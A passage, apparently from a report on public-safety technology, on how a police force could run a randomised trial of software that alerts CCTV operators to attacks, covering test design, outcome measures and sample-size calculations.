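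The force could save time by testing the software on recordings of past attacks. The supplier must not have used those recordings for training, and the force should reduce their quality to match the live stream. The software should also process them in real time, so that it can't use later footage to recognise the start of an attack.

If the results are good enough, the force could switch the alerts on for randomly chosen shifts and off for the rest. Copenhagen's ambulance service instead showed or suppressed individual alerts at random. That method would be less suitable here because operators who expect alerts may stop watching streams without one. Attacks with suppressed alerts might then get a slower response than they would have without the software, which would make the alerts look more useful than they are.

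The researchers should compare all attacks during alert shifts with all attacks during other shifts, including those the software missed. They should measure how long operators took to notice each attack, send help and learn that it had arrived. They should also record injuries to officers and the public, mistaken dispatches, delays to other calls, and times when officers drew weapons after a false alert.

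For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a standard formula gives the number of attacks needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share with that outcome without alerts, and p₂ is the share with alerts. Using 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference.

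If operators sent help within a minute in 50% of attacks without alerts and 65% with them, the trial would need 167 attacks in each group, or 334 in total. At two attacks a week, that would take just over three years. The number would rise somewhat if attacks on the same shift tended to have similar response times.

Showing that alerts reduce injuries would be much harder. If 10% of attacks led to a serious injury without alerts and 8% with them, the trial would need 3,207 attacks in each group. One force would need about 62 years to record enough attacks, but 30 similar forces together could do it in about two. They would have to use the same software version and definitions throughout, or analyse the versions separately.

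A single force could still learn about response times by staging attacks with volunteer officers. If response times typically vary by about 30 seconds around the average, about 142 staged attacks with alerts and 142 without would be enough to detect a ten-second difference. Operators shouldn't know when these will happen, but the dispatch system must stop real officers from rushing to them. Staged attacks can't show whether a faster response prevents injuries, so the larger trial would still be necessary.
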